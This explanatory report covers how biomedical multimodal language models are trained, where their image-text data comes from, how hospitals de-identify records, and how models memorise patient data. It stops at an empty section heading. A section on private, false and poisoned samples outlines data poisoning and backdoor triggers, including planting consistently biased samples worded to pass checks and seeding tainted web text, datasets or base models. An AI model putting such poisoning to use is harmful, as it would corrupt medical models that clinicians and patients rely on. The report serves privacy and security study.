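# Data poisoning and privacy leakage in biomedical multimodal language models

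## What biomedical multimodal language models are and what they learn from

A biomedical multimodal language model ("multimodal model" for short) is a language model that takes medical images and text as input and answers in text. A doctor can give it a chest X-ray with a question and get back a paragraph about the lungs, or a draft report. Developers train these models on large collections of images with accompanying text, such as hospital reports and the captions of journal figures. Some of these image-text samples contain details that identify a patient. Others contain false medical content, usually by accident but sometimes because someone added it deliberately. Ordinary training treats these samples the same as the rest.

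### How developers build and train such a model

LLaVA-Med, which a Microsoft group released in 2023, is a useful example because its design is simple and later work on privacy and data removal often uses it. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers. *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024), a review, identifies this encoder as CLIP ViT-L/14, a general-purpose network trained on web images and their captions. The language model has about seven billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The layer connecting the two is a single matrix, W, which converts each list z from the encoder into a new list h = Wz, of the same kind that the language model uses for words. The language model therefore processes an image as a run of extra "words" in its input. In MedGemma, Google's family of open medical models, each image becomes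 256 of these units, or tokens, according to Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*.

Training goes in stages. During pretraining the language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of general text, and the encoder learns which captions go with which images. Many developers then continue the pretraining on medical text or on medical images with their captions. Fine-tuning comes last, on sets of images with questions and model answers. In the stages that teach the model to write about an image, the quantity that training reduces is usually

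loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | image, question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the t-th token of the answer in the training data. The loss falls when the model gives that token a higher probability. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the token belongs to a correct diagnosis, a wrong one or a patient's surname.

*LLaVA-Med* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes two stages of medical training on top of a general model. In the first stage, the model was trained to reproduce the captions of 600,000 figures, and only the matrix connecting the encoder to the language model changed. In the second, it learned from conversations about 60,000 images, and the language model changed too. A harmful sample, such as one containing a name, can therefore alter only the matrix in the first stage, but in the second it can also alter the language model, which has far more room to store the name.

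Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes more extensive training. Google also retrained the image encoder, using more than 33 million medical image-text pairs. It then continued pretraining the 4-billion-weight model on a mixture containing 10 per cent medical images, making about five passes over the medical data. It added no text-only medical data at this stage because it judged the original general mixture large enough. It added that text later through distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the answers of a larger one. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded good answers about images.

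Most medical models of 2026 are still made by adapting a general model with medical data. *InfiMed2* (2026), which describes a new model, lists Lingshu, Hulu-Med and MedXiaoHe among recent systems. Google released MedGemma 2 on 3 December, and Mohta and Golden (2026), in *Introducing MedGemma 2*, present it as the company's most advanced open model for healthcare. By then, developers had downloaded MedGemma models more than 10 million times and built over 1,000 further models from them, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times) reported in *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2* (2026). A bad sample in the training data of such a base model could therefore affect many other models.

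### Where the data comes from and who checks it

Medical images paired with good text are scarce. *A visual large language foundational model for medical image recognition* (2026) notes that datasets made for one task tend to be small and hard to access, so it gathered material that clinicians had contributed online. Most developers similarly combine whatever sources they can find, and these sources differ a good deal in how carefully their data is checked.

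Hospital archives are probably the best of these sources medically. MIMIC-CXR holds chest X-rays and free-text reports from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and MedGemma's training used 231,483 examples from it. CheXpert, from Stanford, is a similar collection in which software derived the training labels from radiologists' reports. A radiologist looked at each of these images, but the reports were written for patient care, not for training language models. Expert review for machine learning tends to go into test data. One MIMIC-CXR test set in the *MedGemma Technical Report* has labels adjudicated by radiologists. It contains 1,532 examples, fewer than one for every 150 MIMIC-CXR training examples.

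Outsiders can apply to see MIMIC-CXR, but much of the newer hospital data is private. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding 605,732 chest X-ray examples from a hospital system in India and 282,963 CT examples from a chain of American imaging centres, and outside researchers cannot inspect either set. For MedGemma 2, 自由時報 describes the training data as de-identified or licensed. De-identification removes or replaces the details that point to a person. Licensed data may still contain those details, because a licence only determines who may use a record.

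Journal articles are the largest source of images paired with text. PMC-15M contains 15 million captioned figures from PubMed Central, the American archive of free full-text papers. PMC-OA and ROCO, which is limited to radiology, come from the same archive. Editors and peer reviewers read the papers, but software extracts the figures, and a caption can lose its meaning in the process. Many figures have several panels under one caption. To improve quality, Google kept only single-panel images from PMC-OA, 41,853 in total. *InfiMed2* also lists extraction noise as a persistent weakness of data from the literature. Some captions also give little detail, and a quarter of those in PMC-15M have fewer than 30 words.

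MM-Skin, a set of skin images with explanations, comes from textbooks. Textbooks have editors, but old editions stay in circulation long after the advice in them has changed. Web text is the least checked source, and every multimodal model is built on a general language model that was trained on a great deal of it before any medical training began.

Other models generate the rest of the training text. For LLaVA-Med's second stage, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 each figure's caption, and in one version also the sentences in the paper that mention the figure. They asked it to write a conversation as if it could see the image, which it could not, and no person annotated the results. In the example they print, the caption reports a large cavitating lesion in the right lung. GPT-4's answer adds a paragraph on possible causes, including tuberculosis, none of which was in the source. The addition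 is medically reasonable, but the evaluation would have been unlikely to reveal an error, since GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers and graded the results. On that scale, the model scored 23.3 after the first stage and 50.2 after training on the conversations, compared with 36.1 for the general model it started from, so developers have a strong reason to keep using generated text.

The practice has since grown. *GMAI-VL & GMAI-VL-5.5M* (2024) describes merging 219 datasets, using GPT-4o to write detailed image descriptions guided by the existing annotations, and translating about 30 per cent of the English pairs into Chinese. Generated data can improve privacy. MedGemma 1.5 was trained to read health records partly on synthetic ones, which describe no real patient. However, any mistake that the generating model makes regularly will recur in the training set.

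### Private samples, false samples and poisoning

*From Learning to Unlearning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the harmful samples into two kinds. A private sample contains information about an identifiable patient that should not be there, such as a name or an appointment date. Where US law applies, much of this is protected health information (PHI), which is health information that can be tied to an identifiable person. A false sample contains a wrong diagnosis or advice that medicine has abandoned. The two kinds need different checks because a private sample is usually true, so comparing it with a medical reference would not reveal the problem, and a false sample may not mention a patient. A sample can also be both, for instance when a report that still has a patient's name on it is paired with another patient's scan.

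An accidental error is a false, outdated or mislabelled sample that nobody planted. In data poisoning, somebody deliberately plants or alters samples to make the trained model misbehave. The misbehaviour may be general, or it may be a backdoor, which stays hidden until the input contains a chosen signal called the trigger.

A poisoned sample and an honest mistake can contain identical text, and the model will learn the same thing from both. They differ in how they are distributed. Accidental errors tend to scatter: one report omits a "no", another swaps left for right, and correct reports outnumber both. An attacker can make every planted sample bias the model in the same direction and word each one to pass the checks in use. Accidental errors can also share a direction, as when thousands of web pages copy an outdated guideline. A hospital can therefore estimate next year's accidental errors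 from last year's, but past error rates are a poor guide to what an attacker will do.

### One X-ray from hospital to model

Ana Ruiz, an invented patient aged 61, comes to a city hospital with a cough. The X-ray machine writes the first private details, her name and hospital number, into the image file, and some machines also write them onto the picture itself. If the technician still has the previous patient's record open, Ana's X-ray will also carry that patient's age and history, an accidental error made before any doctor has looked at the image.

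Suppose a radiologist dictates that there is no fluid around the lungs, that a small shadow at the base of the right lung is unchanged since March, and that the result was telephoned to the patient's daughter, Lucía. If the speech software misses the word "no", the report will describe fluid that is not there. The daughter's name is also private, but a program looking for the patient's name may overlook it.

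A year later the hospital exports its archive for research. Software removes identifiers from the files and the text, with varying success. A script matches films to reports by number, and an error can pair Ana's report with another patient's film. Even a correctly matched report can mislead a model. "Unchanged since March" made sense to a radiologist who could see both films, but a model shown only one can only learn to invent comparisons. Presumably for this reason, Google removed such remarks from chest X-ray reports before pretraining (*MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*).

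Next, a developer uses a language model to turn the report into questions and answers, and the model rewrites "shadow, infection possible" as "the X-ray shows pneumonia". Meanwhile, Ana's doctor has published her X-ray in a case report, with her age, her town and an unusual diagnosis. The figure reaches the same training set through PubMed Central, without passing through the hospital's software.

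Attackers can poison a model at most of these points, but the access they need varies. Altering reports before export would require someone inside the hospital or its systems, while posting false medical text on a website that a crawler will visit requires no access. An attacker can also publish a tainted dataset or base model for others to build on.

During training, "Lucía" counts towards the loss in the same way as "right". Whether the trained model can repeat the name depends on memorisation, which is the retention of details from particular records rather than general patterns. Memorisation does not include records that a model looks up while answering, as MedGemma 2 can do in an authorised hospital system, because those records enter as input and do not change the weights.

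### Why nobody reads every sample

A reviewer who spends one minute per sample and works 1,800 hours a year would need 10,000 hours, or five and a half years, to check the 600,000 captions used in LLaVA-Med's first stage. Training the model on them took about seven hours on eight graphics processors. Checking all of PMC-15M would take 250,000 hours, or about 139 years. One minute might be enough to spot a phone number, but checking a diagnosis requires reading the scan again. At five minutes each, the MIMIC-CXR examples in MedGemma's training set alone would take a radiologist more than ten years.

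Reading a random sample is practical and gives a fair estimate of how common ordinary errors are, but it is nearly useless for finding rare ones. If 60 of the 600,000 captions are harmful and a reviewer reads 1,000 at random, the chance of seeing even one harmful caption is about 10 per cent. Correcting a model after training is also expensive. Xu and colleagues consider retraining models of this size from scratch impractical, particularly as patients keep withdrawing consent and medical knowledge keeps changing. Researchers are therefore interested in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of chosen samples from a trained model.

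### How to read the scores of an automatic test

That leaves automatic tests, which score each record and flag those above a threshold. Suppose a test gives four harmful reports scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.55, the test catches three of the four harmful reports (a true-positive rate of 75 per cent) and wrongly flags one of the five harmless ones (a false-positive rate of 20 per cent). Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the false-positive rate to zero, but it also lowers the true-positive rate to 50 per cent.

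The AUC, or area under the curve, describes the test without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In the example, the harmful report scores higher in 16 of the 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless report, so the AUC is 16/20 = 0.8.

Privacy audits use the same measures but define positives differently. Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data, and the positives are the records that were. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) calculate an AUC for each record, which is the chance that a model trained on the record shows more confidence about it than a model trained without it. In *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language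 Large Models via Parameter Gradients*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026) report the AUC together with the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, because a false positive in their setting means wrongly accusing a developer of using someone's data.

A false-positive rate of 5 per cent can still be far too high for data cleaning. If 1,000 of a million reports are harmful, a test with that rate would wrongly flag 49,950 harmless ones. Reading those at a minute each would take a reviewer more than 800 hours, on top of the time spent on the harmful reports the test caught.

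## Removing identifiers from clinical notes and images

Hospitals normally de-identify records before releasing them for research or model training. Current software handles names and dates in fixed fields almost perfectly. It is less reliable with free text and with writing inside images, and some identifying information is not text.

### Where a record identifies its patient

Clinical notes and letters contain direct identifiers, such as a name or an address, and indirect ones, which point to a person only in combination (*What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*). Most of the names in a report belong to staff. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) reports 6,901 words that were part of a name across 3,650 radiology and pathology reports from a group of British hospitals,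 and only 31 of them came from patients' names. A doctor's name still narrows down who the patient could be, because it suggests a hospital and a department.

Scans are usually stored as DICOM files, which combine the image with a header of labelled fields. The patient's name and birth date have their own fields, but other fields, such as "Additional Patient History", accept free text, and each manufacturer adds private fields that follow no common standard. A program that edits only the header will miss the "burned-in" text that some machines, especially ultrasound scanners, write onto the image.

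The anatomy in an image can also identify a patient. A CT or MRI scan of the head includes the skin, so software can reconstruct a three-dimensional face from the slices, and a face-recognition program can compare it with photographs. In chest X-rays, the ribs, spine, heart outline and old fractures differ enough between people for a program to learn to tell whether two X-rays show the same person. If one X-ray has a name attached, a match links that name to the other X-ray and any diagnosis in its report.

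### What the law counts as de-identified

The American health privacy law, HIPAA, offers hospitals two routes. Under the first, Safe Harbor, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier belonging to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

- names, places smaller than a state (apart from the first three digits of most postcodes), and dates more exact than a year, including ages over 89;
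- telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses;
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers, and the serial numbers of vehicles and devices;
- biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, full-face photographs and comparable images, and any other unique number, characteristic or code.

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Safe Harbor's main advantage is legal certainty. *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018) notes that following a list set by law reduces a hospital's liability, but that losing details such as where patients live can make research less accurate. The last item on the list is also vaguer than the rest. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, argue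 that it covers local shorthand such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, which a program working from the named categories would not be designed to remove.

The second route is expert determination, in which a qualified person, typically a statistician, certifies that the risk of a recipient identifying a patient is very small. The expert can leave useful details in place if the recipient is trustworthy and has little other data to match them against. HIPAA gives no figure for "very small", but the privacy commissioner of Ontario has used a threshold of 0.09, or about one chance in eleven, according to *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026).

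The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, rather than listing identifiers to remove. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) points out that this includes a face without a name and information that is already public. Data are anonymous only when nobody could identify the person by any means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A hospital that replaces names with codes but keeps the key therefore still holds personal data.

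*Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) adds that data owners under GDPR should reduce the risk of linking a cleaned document back to its original. Someone with access to the hospital's archive could search it for an unusual phrase from the cleaned note and find the patient's file. A note can therefore satisfy Safe Harbor without meeting GDPR's standard for anonymisation.

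### Cleaning file headers

Header cleaning relies mostly on fixed rules. A program looks up each field in a table and keeps it, deletes it or replaces its value. The code numbers that link the slices of a scan need consistent replacements, or nobody could reassemble the scan. The program shifts all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, which differs between patients, to preserve the interval between two X-rays.

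The largest public test of these methods is MIDI-B, a challenge that the US National Cancer Institute and its partners ran in 2024. *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (Pei, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers inserted invented identifiers into real scans. Ten teams then cleaned 29,660 image files from 322 patients. The teams correctly performed between 97.91 and 99.93 per cent of the required actions. *A DICOM Image De-identification Algorithm in the MIDI-B Challenge* (Jiang, Xie and Wan, 2025) describes the runner-up, which scored 99.92 per cent.

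These totals are a poor measure of privacy because about 85 per cent of the 581,265 actions involved leaving something harmless in place, and only 5,816 involved removing identifiers from text fields. Counting partial removals as errors, the winning team made 142 errors on those 5,816 actions (2.4 per cent), the runner-up 326 (5.6 per cent) and the weakest team 1,338 (23 per cent). The winner also made errors on 11 of the 15 actions for text burned into images. If each of the ten types of action had counted equally, the winner would have come eighth and the German Cancer Research Center first. The Center's entry made 103 text-removal errors and none on burned-in text. *A Hybrid AI-based and Rule-based Approach to DICOM De-identification* (Haghiri, 2025) describes that entry as a combination of rules, a language model and a program that reads text in images.

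Some errors damaged the data without protecting anyone. One scan description in the test mentioned a breast mass and then gave an invented identity number. One submission deleted the word "MASS" and kept the number. Several teams had refined their search patterns over years at their own hospitals and still had to adjust them for the MIDI-B challenge, so a hospital that installs one of these tools should probably expect more errors than the tool made in the challenge.

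### Cleaning free text

The oldest text-cleaning tools use patterns and dictionaries. A pattern can find a telephone number in a standard format, but it cannot distinguish the month "May" from the surname. Named-entity recognition uses a network trained on marked-up notes to label words as names, places, dates and so on. More recently, researchers have given whole notes to general language models and instructed them to list or replace the identifiers.

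Evaluations report recall, the share of real identifiers that the tool found, and precision, the share of the tool's findings that were real identifiers. Low recall leaves private details in the data, and low precision removes medical content.

People also miss identifiers. *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* (2019) cites a 2008 experiment in which 14 clinicians marked identifiers in 130 notes, with recall between 63 and 94 per cent. The best recent tools do better. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, compared older tools with a language model small enough to run on one graphics card inside a hospital. Running the model locally matters because data agreements often forbid sending notes to an outside service. The table gives some results from Burkin and the two hospital studies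 already mentioned.

| Study | Records | Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuo and colleagues | British radiology and pathology reports | Microsoft Azure service | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| | | GPT-4 (early 2024 version) | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| | | Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 7.7% |
| Palacios and colleagues | 100 notes on children with cancer | OpenMed (entity recognition) | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88.3% |
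| Burkin | Intensive-care nursing notes | Philter (rules) | 91.5% | 6.7% |
| | | Stanford/Penn (entity recognition) | 96.1% | 63.6% |
| | | Local language model and patterns | 96.5% | 83.2% |
| | | The same with entity recognition | 98.9% | 54.3% |
| Burkin | Discharge summaries | Stanford/Penn | 73.8% | 98.3% |
| | | Local language model, patterns and entity recognition | 95.3% | 95.9% |

The studies count matches differently, so small differences between their results mean little. Burkin credits a tool with finding an identifier if it masks any part of the identifier, while Palacios and colleagues count partial masking as a miss. Within each study, though, there is a clear trade-off between catching identifiers and keeping clinical content. Llama 3 8B missed almost no identifiers because it deleted much of the report, including diagnoses. The Stanford/Penn tool's recall fell from 96 to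 74 per cent when it moved from nursing notes to discharge summaries. Most of that drop came from names that Burkin's software had inserted into blanks, so the tool might do better on real summaries.

A tool can also do well on average but poorly on one category of identifier or report. In *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026), the main tool found every patient's name in a set of hospital notes but only 73 per cent of professions, although there were just 31 of those. Kuo and colleagues found that GPT-4 did much worse on X-ray reports of bones and joints than on general pathology reports. Many fractures are named after the doctor who first described them, so a program that deletes surnames could easily delete the name of the fracture by mistake.

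The most worrying result is that the human answer keys were incomplete. Palacios and colleagues found that the language models had removed 414 items that the human annotators had left unmarked. An expert reviewed 49 of these, and all were identifiers, mostly local names for buildings and operating rooms. When the researchers corrected the answer key for the ten notes with the largest disagreements, Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall on those notes fell from 97.2 to 84.7 per cent, because it too had left many local terms in place. Adding the hospital's own types of identifier to the instructions raised recall to 98.0 per cent. The ten notes were the worst cases, so the drop across a whole archive would be smaller, but published recall figures are probably somewhat too high.

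Checking the output with the same model did not help. When Burkin had the language model review its own findings, it rejected about a quarter of the true identifiers.

Language models can also introduce false content while removing private content. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns that incorrect de-identification may change clinically relevant facts. In the study by Kuo and colleagues, the small model Gemma 7B added treatment recommendations and an injury the patient had never had. A developer who trained on its output would be training on false clinical information. Burkin's design avoids this by asking the model only for a list of identifiers. Ordinary software then searches the original note for each one and ignores any that do not appear there.

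### Replacing identifiers with realistic substitutes

After finding an identifier, the hospital must decide what to replace it with. In MIMIC-IV-Note, a collection of discharge summaries from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-CXR, identifiers are replaced with blanks. Any real name that was missed is then easy to spot because few names remain in the text.

The alternative is to replace identifiers with surrogates, which are invented names, dates and places. If a tool finds and replaces 95 of 100 names, a reader sees 100 names and cannot easily tell which five are real. Researchers call this "hiding in plain sight". It works less well for identifiers the tool misses repeatedly, because a real hospital name that appears thousands of times among varied surrogates would stand out. Surrogates also have to make medical sense, because a new date that puts an operation before the diagnosis would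 make the record false.

### Text in the picture, and faces

Software for removing burned-in text first locates it with optical character recognition. According to *Exploring AI-based System Design for Pixel-level Protected Health Information Detection* (2025), some systems then remove all the text, while others read it and remove only the identifiers. Removing everything is safer for privacy but deletes labels that help interpret the image. In the MIDI-B challenge, one submission covered the label "SEMI-UPRIGHT", which records how the patient was positioned. Another removed only half of a patient's name. The challenge scored only 15 such actions, so it gives little indication of how often these mistakes would happen in practice.

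*Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a multimodal model trained to do both steps at once, drawing a box around each piece of sensitive text. The paper reports that the model clearly outperformed existing methods.

Covering text in an image with a solid block is safer than blurring it. *From Redaction to Restoration* (2026) cautions that image-sharpening methods may be able to reverse blurring. Some systems instead replace the text with realistic tissue, which looks better, but a model may then learn from anatomy that no patient had.

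"Defacing" programs delete or distort the face in head scans before release, which can make the scans unsuitable for work on the eyes, sinuses or jaw. Chest X-rays have no real equivalent, because radiologists need to see the ribs and heart that distinguish one patient from another. A hospital can limit who receives the X-rays and what other information comes with them, but it cannot make the anatomy anonymous. MIDI-B did not test whether patients could be identified from their faces in head scans or their anatomy in chest X-rays.

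### What 99 per cent recall leaves behind

In a hypothetical archive of one million notes with ten identifiers each, a tool with 99 per cent recall would miss 100,000 identifiers. If the misses fell at random, 9.6 per cent of the notes (1 − 0.99¹⁰) would still contain at least one. At 95 per cent recall, which the Azure service achieved on the British reports, 500,000 identifiers would remain, and about 40 per cent of the notes would contain at least one.

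Higher recall usually means losing more medical content. Burkin's highest-recall tool had a precision of 54 per cent on nursing notes. At that precision, removing the 9.9 million identifiers would also remove more than eight million harmless passages, although most would be only a word or two long.

The 100,000 missed identifiers would not expose 100,000 patients, since many would be staff names or isolated dates. In *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, for example, the best model had a note-level recall of 93.3 per cent on 3,000 emergency department notes, so roughly one note in fifteen still contained an identifier. Names remained in only four notes, and in one of those the name was the patient's.

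### Identifying people from harmless details

Even perfect recall would not make every record anonymous. Ana Ruiz, the invented patient from earlier, is 61, and her doctor published her age, town and unusual diagnosis. A town of 40,000 people has roughly 250 women aged 61. If the disease affects one person in 5,000, the expected number of other women in town who match is about 0.05. A neighbour who knows that Ana has been ill could be almost certain that the case report is about her.

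Palacios and colleagues describe a study that re-identified patients in hospital discharge records from Washington State. The records listed the hospital, diagnosis and attending doctor but no names or addresses. The researcher used news reports about 81 named patients to uniquely match 35 of them to their records. Knolle and colleagues note a growing recognition that replacing names with codes does not prevent re-identification in large, detailed datasets.

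Before releasing a cleaned case summary, hospitals can test whether it could still identify the patient. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* simulates an attacker who uses a language model to extract clues from the summary and then ranks the people in a database by how well they fit. The method produces a shortlist that contains the true patient with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If the shortlist has only three people on it, the hospital can remove more details or withhold the summary. The result depends on the database, however, and a relative or colleague may know things about the patient that no database contains.

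There is also a limit to how much detail can be removed, because age, sex, diagnosis and the course of the disease are the reasons for training on the record. Rare diseases are the most identifying and the hardest to find examples of.

### Medical records in public image collections

All of these methods assume that a hospital removes identifiers from a record before anyone else obtains it, but images from the web may never have gone through that process. In September 2022, an artist known as Lapine found private photographs of herself after surgery in LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion image-text pairs. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 465* records that the news site Ars Technica confirmed the find and reported thousands of similar patient photographs. The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample* adds that searches for disease names returned images of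 other patients, and that the collection includes X-rays.

Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool, a successor with 12.8 billion pairs, more systematically. They downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of it in April 2025, used software to flag possible personal information, and checked the results by eye. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and the caption gave the child's full name and condition. From the sample, they estimated that the full collection contains at least 136,000 CVs of people they could trace online, some of which mention a disability. CommonPool's curators had blurred faces automatically, but Hong and colleagues estimated that the blurring software had missed at least 100 million faces.

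The audit does not give a reliable count of medical records. The software flagged about 8,900 captions in the sample as containing medical information, but many of its detections were wrong, and the researchers did not check this category the way they checked the CVs. Some kinds of medical image are likely to be common because people share them socially. *Privacy in Image Datasets* (2026) points out that expectant parents often post ultrasound scans to announce a pregnancy, and that these scans can reveal health problems in the parent or the fetus.

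Getting such material removed is difficult. Hong and colleagues report that when a person asked LAION to take down their leaked medical records, one of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. CommonPool likewise distributes links, and each user downloads the images separately. By April 2025 about 21 per cent of the links in the sample no longer worked. The captions, including any names in them, stay in the dataset even when the image is gone.

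## How models memorise and reproduce patient data

A trained model can reproduce parts of its training records even though it does not store them as files, because the weights that help it predict a record also retain some of that record's details. Which details it retains depends largely on how unusual they are and how often they appear in training.

### Why training stores rare strings

Each token adds −ln p to the training loss, where p is the probability the model gave it. After "no pleural", a trained model might give "effusion" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.1. After "telephoned to the patient's daughter", it might give "Lucía" a probability of 0.0001, for a loss of 9.2. The model calculates p from a score for each token. The gradient that raises the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it is about ten times as large for "Lucía" as for "effusion".

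Thousands of other reports contain "no pleural effusion", and the model learns the phrase from all of them together. It can't predict the name of Ana Ruiz's daughter from general patterns in medicine or English, so it can lower the loss on that name only by linking it to whatever is distinctive about this one report. Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* that models memorise rare sequences at much higher rates than common text, and that this can happen without overfitting, the stage at which further training makes a model worse on new data.

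A single training update on a string is often too weak to last, because later samples move the same weights in other directions. The strings most likely to be memorised are therefore rare in the dataset as a whole but repeated within it, such as a surname at the top of forty notes about one patient. In *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye found that an altered copy of a passage can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one. Hospital records contain many altered copies, since doctors often paste the previous day's note and edit it. Software that removes duplicates from training data tends to leave these copies in place.

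Each additional epoch, or complete pass through the training data, repeats every record. Larger models also memorise more, presumably because they have more weights for storing details that fit no general pattern.

### Recall and inference

A model can make a correct statement about a patient without leaking data. Suppose Ana's record was in the training data. If a user types the opening of her report and the model continues with the original sentence about Lucía, that is verbatim recall. Comparing the output with the record would reveal the match.

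A model can also recall an attribute of a patient without repeating any of the record's wording. Given Ana's age, her town and a complaint of knee pain, it might name her unusual diagnosis, which none of those details suggests. If the user describes weight loss and a persistent cough, and the model suggests tuberculosis, it has made a sound clinical inference and would have given the same answer without Ana's record in its training data. Checking directly whether an answer depends on her record would mean training a second model without it, so researchers usually look for indirect signs.

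### Verbatim recall in medical language models

The most detailed measurements for medical text come from Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*. They tested language models that had undergone continued pretraining on medical text. They gave each model the first 50 to 500 tokens of a document from its training data and let it write up to 500 more. They counted a document as memorised if the output matched the original for at least 30 consecutive tokens (roughly 20 words). They ran the same test on general models without the medical training, because these can also match some passages. The table shows the share of documents memorised with 50-token prompts.

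| Training text | General model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | Llama 2 7B: 1.23% | Meditron 7B: 10.48% |
| | | Meditron 70B: 21.78% |
| Clinical guidelines | Llama 3 8B: 5.77% | Med-Llama-3 8B: 11.33% |
| Hospital notes (MIMIC-III) | Llama 2 7B: 0.10% | Me-LLaMA 13B: 15.32% |
| Full journal articles | Llama 2 7B: 0.18% | Meditron 7B: 0.25% |
| | | Meditron 70B: 0.41% |
| Journal abstracts | Llama 2 7B: 0.51% | Meditron 7B: 0.50% |
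| | | Meditron 70B: 0.59% |

The larger Meditron model has ten times as many weights as the smaller one and memorised about twice as much of the guidelines. The type of text made a much larger difference. Li and colleagues put the usual memorisation rate for general models at about 0.1 per cent and suggest that medical models memorise more because medical text is so uniform. This explanation fits the results for guidelines and hospital notes better than those for journal articles, where the rates are not far above 0.1 per cent.

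Much of what the models memorised was harmless. The researchers read 400 longer matches from Meditron 7B's output on the guidelines, and 192 were the same disclaimer from WikiDoc, a medical website. Others were drug instructions and patient-care advice, which developers want a medical model to know. The 15 per cent figure for hospital notes is more worrying, but it does not measure the share of patients exposed, because the MIMIC-III collection is de-identified and its notes share a lot of standard phrasing.

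Li and colleagues measured how much private detail a model exposes after training on patient records. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to diagnose patients, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health that still contained identifiers. After fine-tuning, the model's first diagnosis was correct for 54.8 per cent of new patients, up from 48.6 per cent. With 50-token prompts, the fine-tuned model reproduced 30-token runs from 2.3 per cent of the training records, while the original model reproduced none. With 500-token prompts, the rates were 28.2 per cent for the fine-tuned model and 7.2 per cent for the original. The original model had not trained on these records, so its matches probably came from standard phrases and from details already in the long prompts.

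Across 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 items of PHI that the researchers confirmed against the original records. These were 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. A model can guess some ages correctly, so the names are stronger evidence of memorisation, although some will have belonged to staff. The paper's example is a doctor's signature on a report, with an invented name.

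The team also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with their source records. They found 98 sensitive details outside the usual definitions of PHI, including 19 histories of substance use or other abuse. They counted 30 items of PHI that the detection software had missed, but 23 were only the patient's gender, which is not on HIPAA's list of identifiers. The histories are the more serious finding, because a tool that removes names and dates would leave them in place.

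Fine-tuning Med-Llama-3 on the same records for more epochs increased memorisation. Diagnostic accuracy peaked at the seventh epoch, when the memorisation rate was 7.5 per cent. By the tenth, the rate had reached 11.6 per cent and accuracy had fallen. Stopping at the seventh epoch was therefore better for both privacy and accuracy than continuing to the tenth, but memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth.

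A memorisation test that requires 30 matching tokens can miss shorter facts. Li and colleagues removed one answer option from exam questions in Med-Llama-3's training data and asked for another option. Med-Llama-3 restored the missing option exactly in 15.0 per cent of cases, compared with 6.5 per cent for the general Llama 3. On the 30-token test, Med-Llama-3 scored 4.2 per cent and Llama 3 scored 3.1 per cent. A patient's name is only a few tokens long, so a model with a low score on the 30-token test may still recall it.

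### What survives further training

Developers often fine-tune a medical model again for a particular task, and the model can retain much of what it had memorised. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meditron 7B on exam questions and compared the passages it reproduced before and afterwards. They report that up to 87 per cent of the memorised content remained.

The 87 per cent overlap is for clinical guidelines with 500-token prompts. It is the number of passages that the model reproduced both before and after fine-tuning, divided by the number it reproduced at either stage. In the other settings, the overlap was between 50 and 76 per cent. The calculation also counts passages that the model reproduced only after fine-tuning, which lowers the result. Of the passages that the model reproduced before fine-tuning, it still reproduced about 93 per cent afterwards for clinical guidelines with 500-token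 prompts, and at least 59 per cent in every setting.

The persistence is less surprising because the team fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Retraining all the weights might have removed more of what the model had memorised. Meditron's medical training used guidelines and journal text, so the experiment did not measure how well patient notes persist. Still, LoRA is a common way to adapt a model and takes relatively little compute, and a hospital that uses it should assume that its version retains much of what the base model had memorised.

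### Recall of sensitive diagnoses

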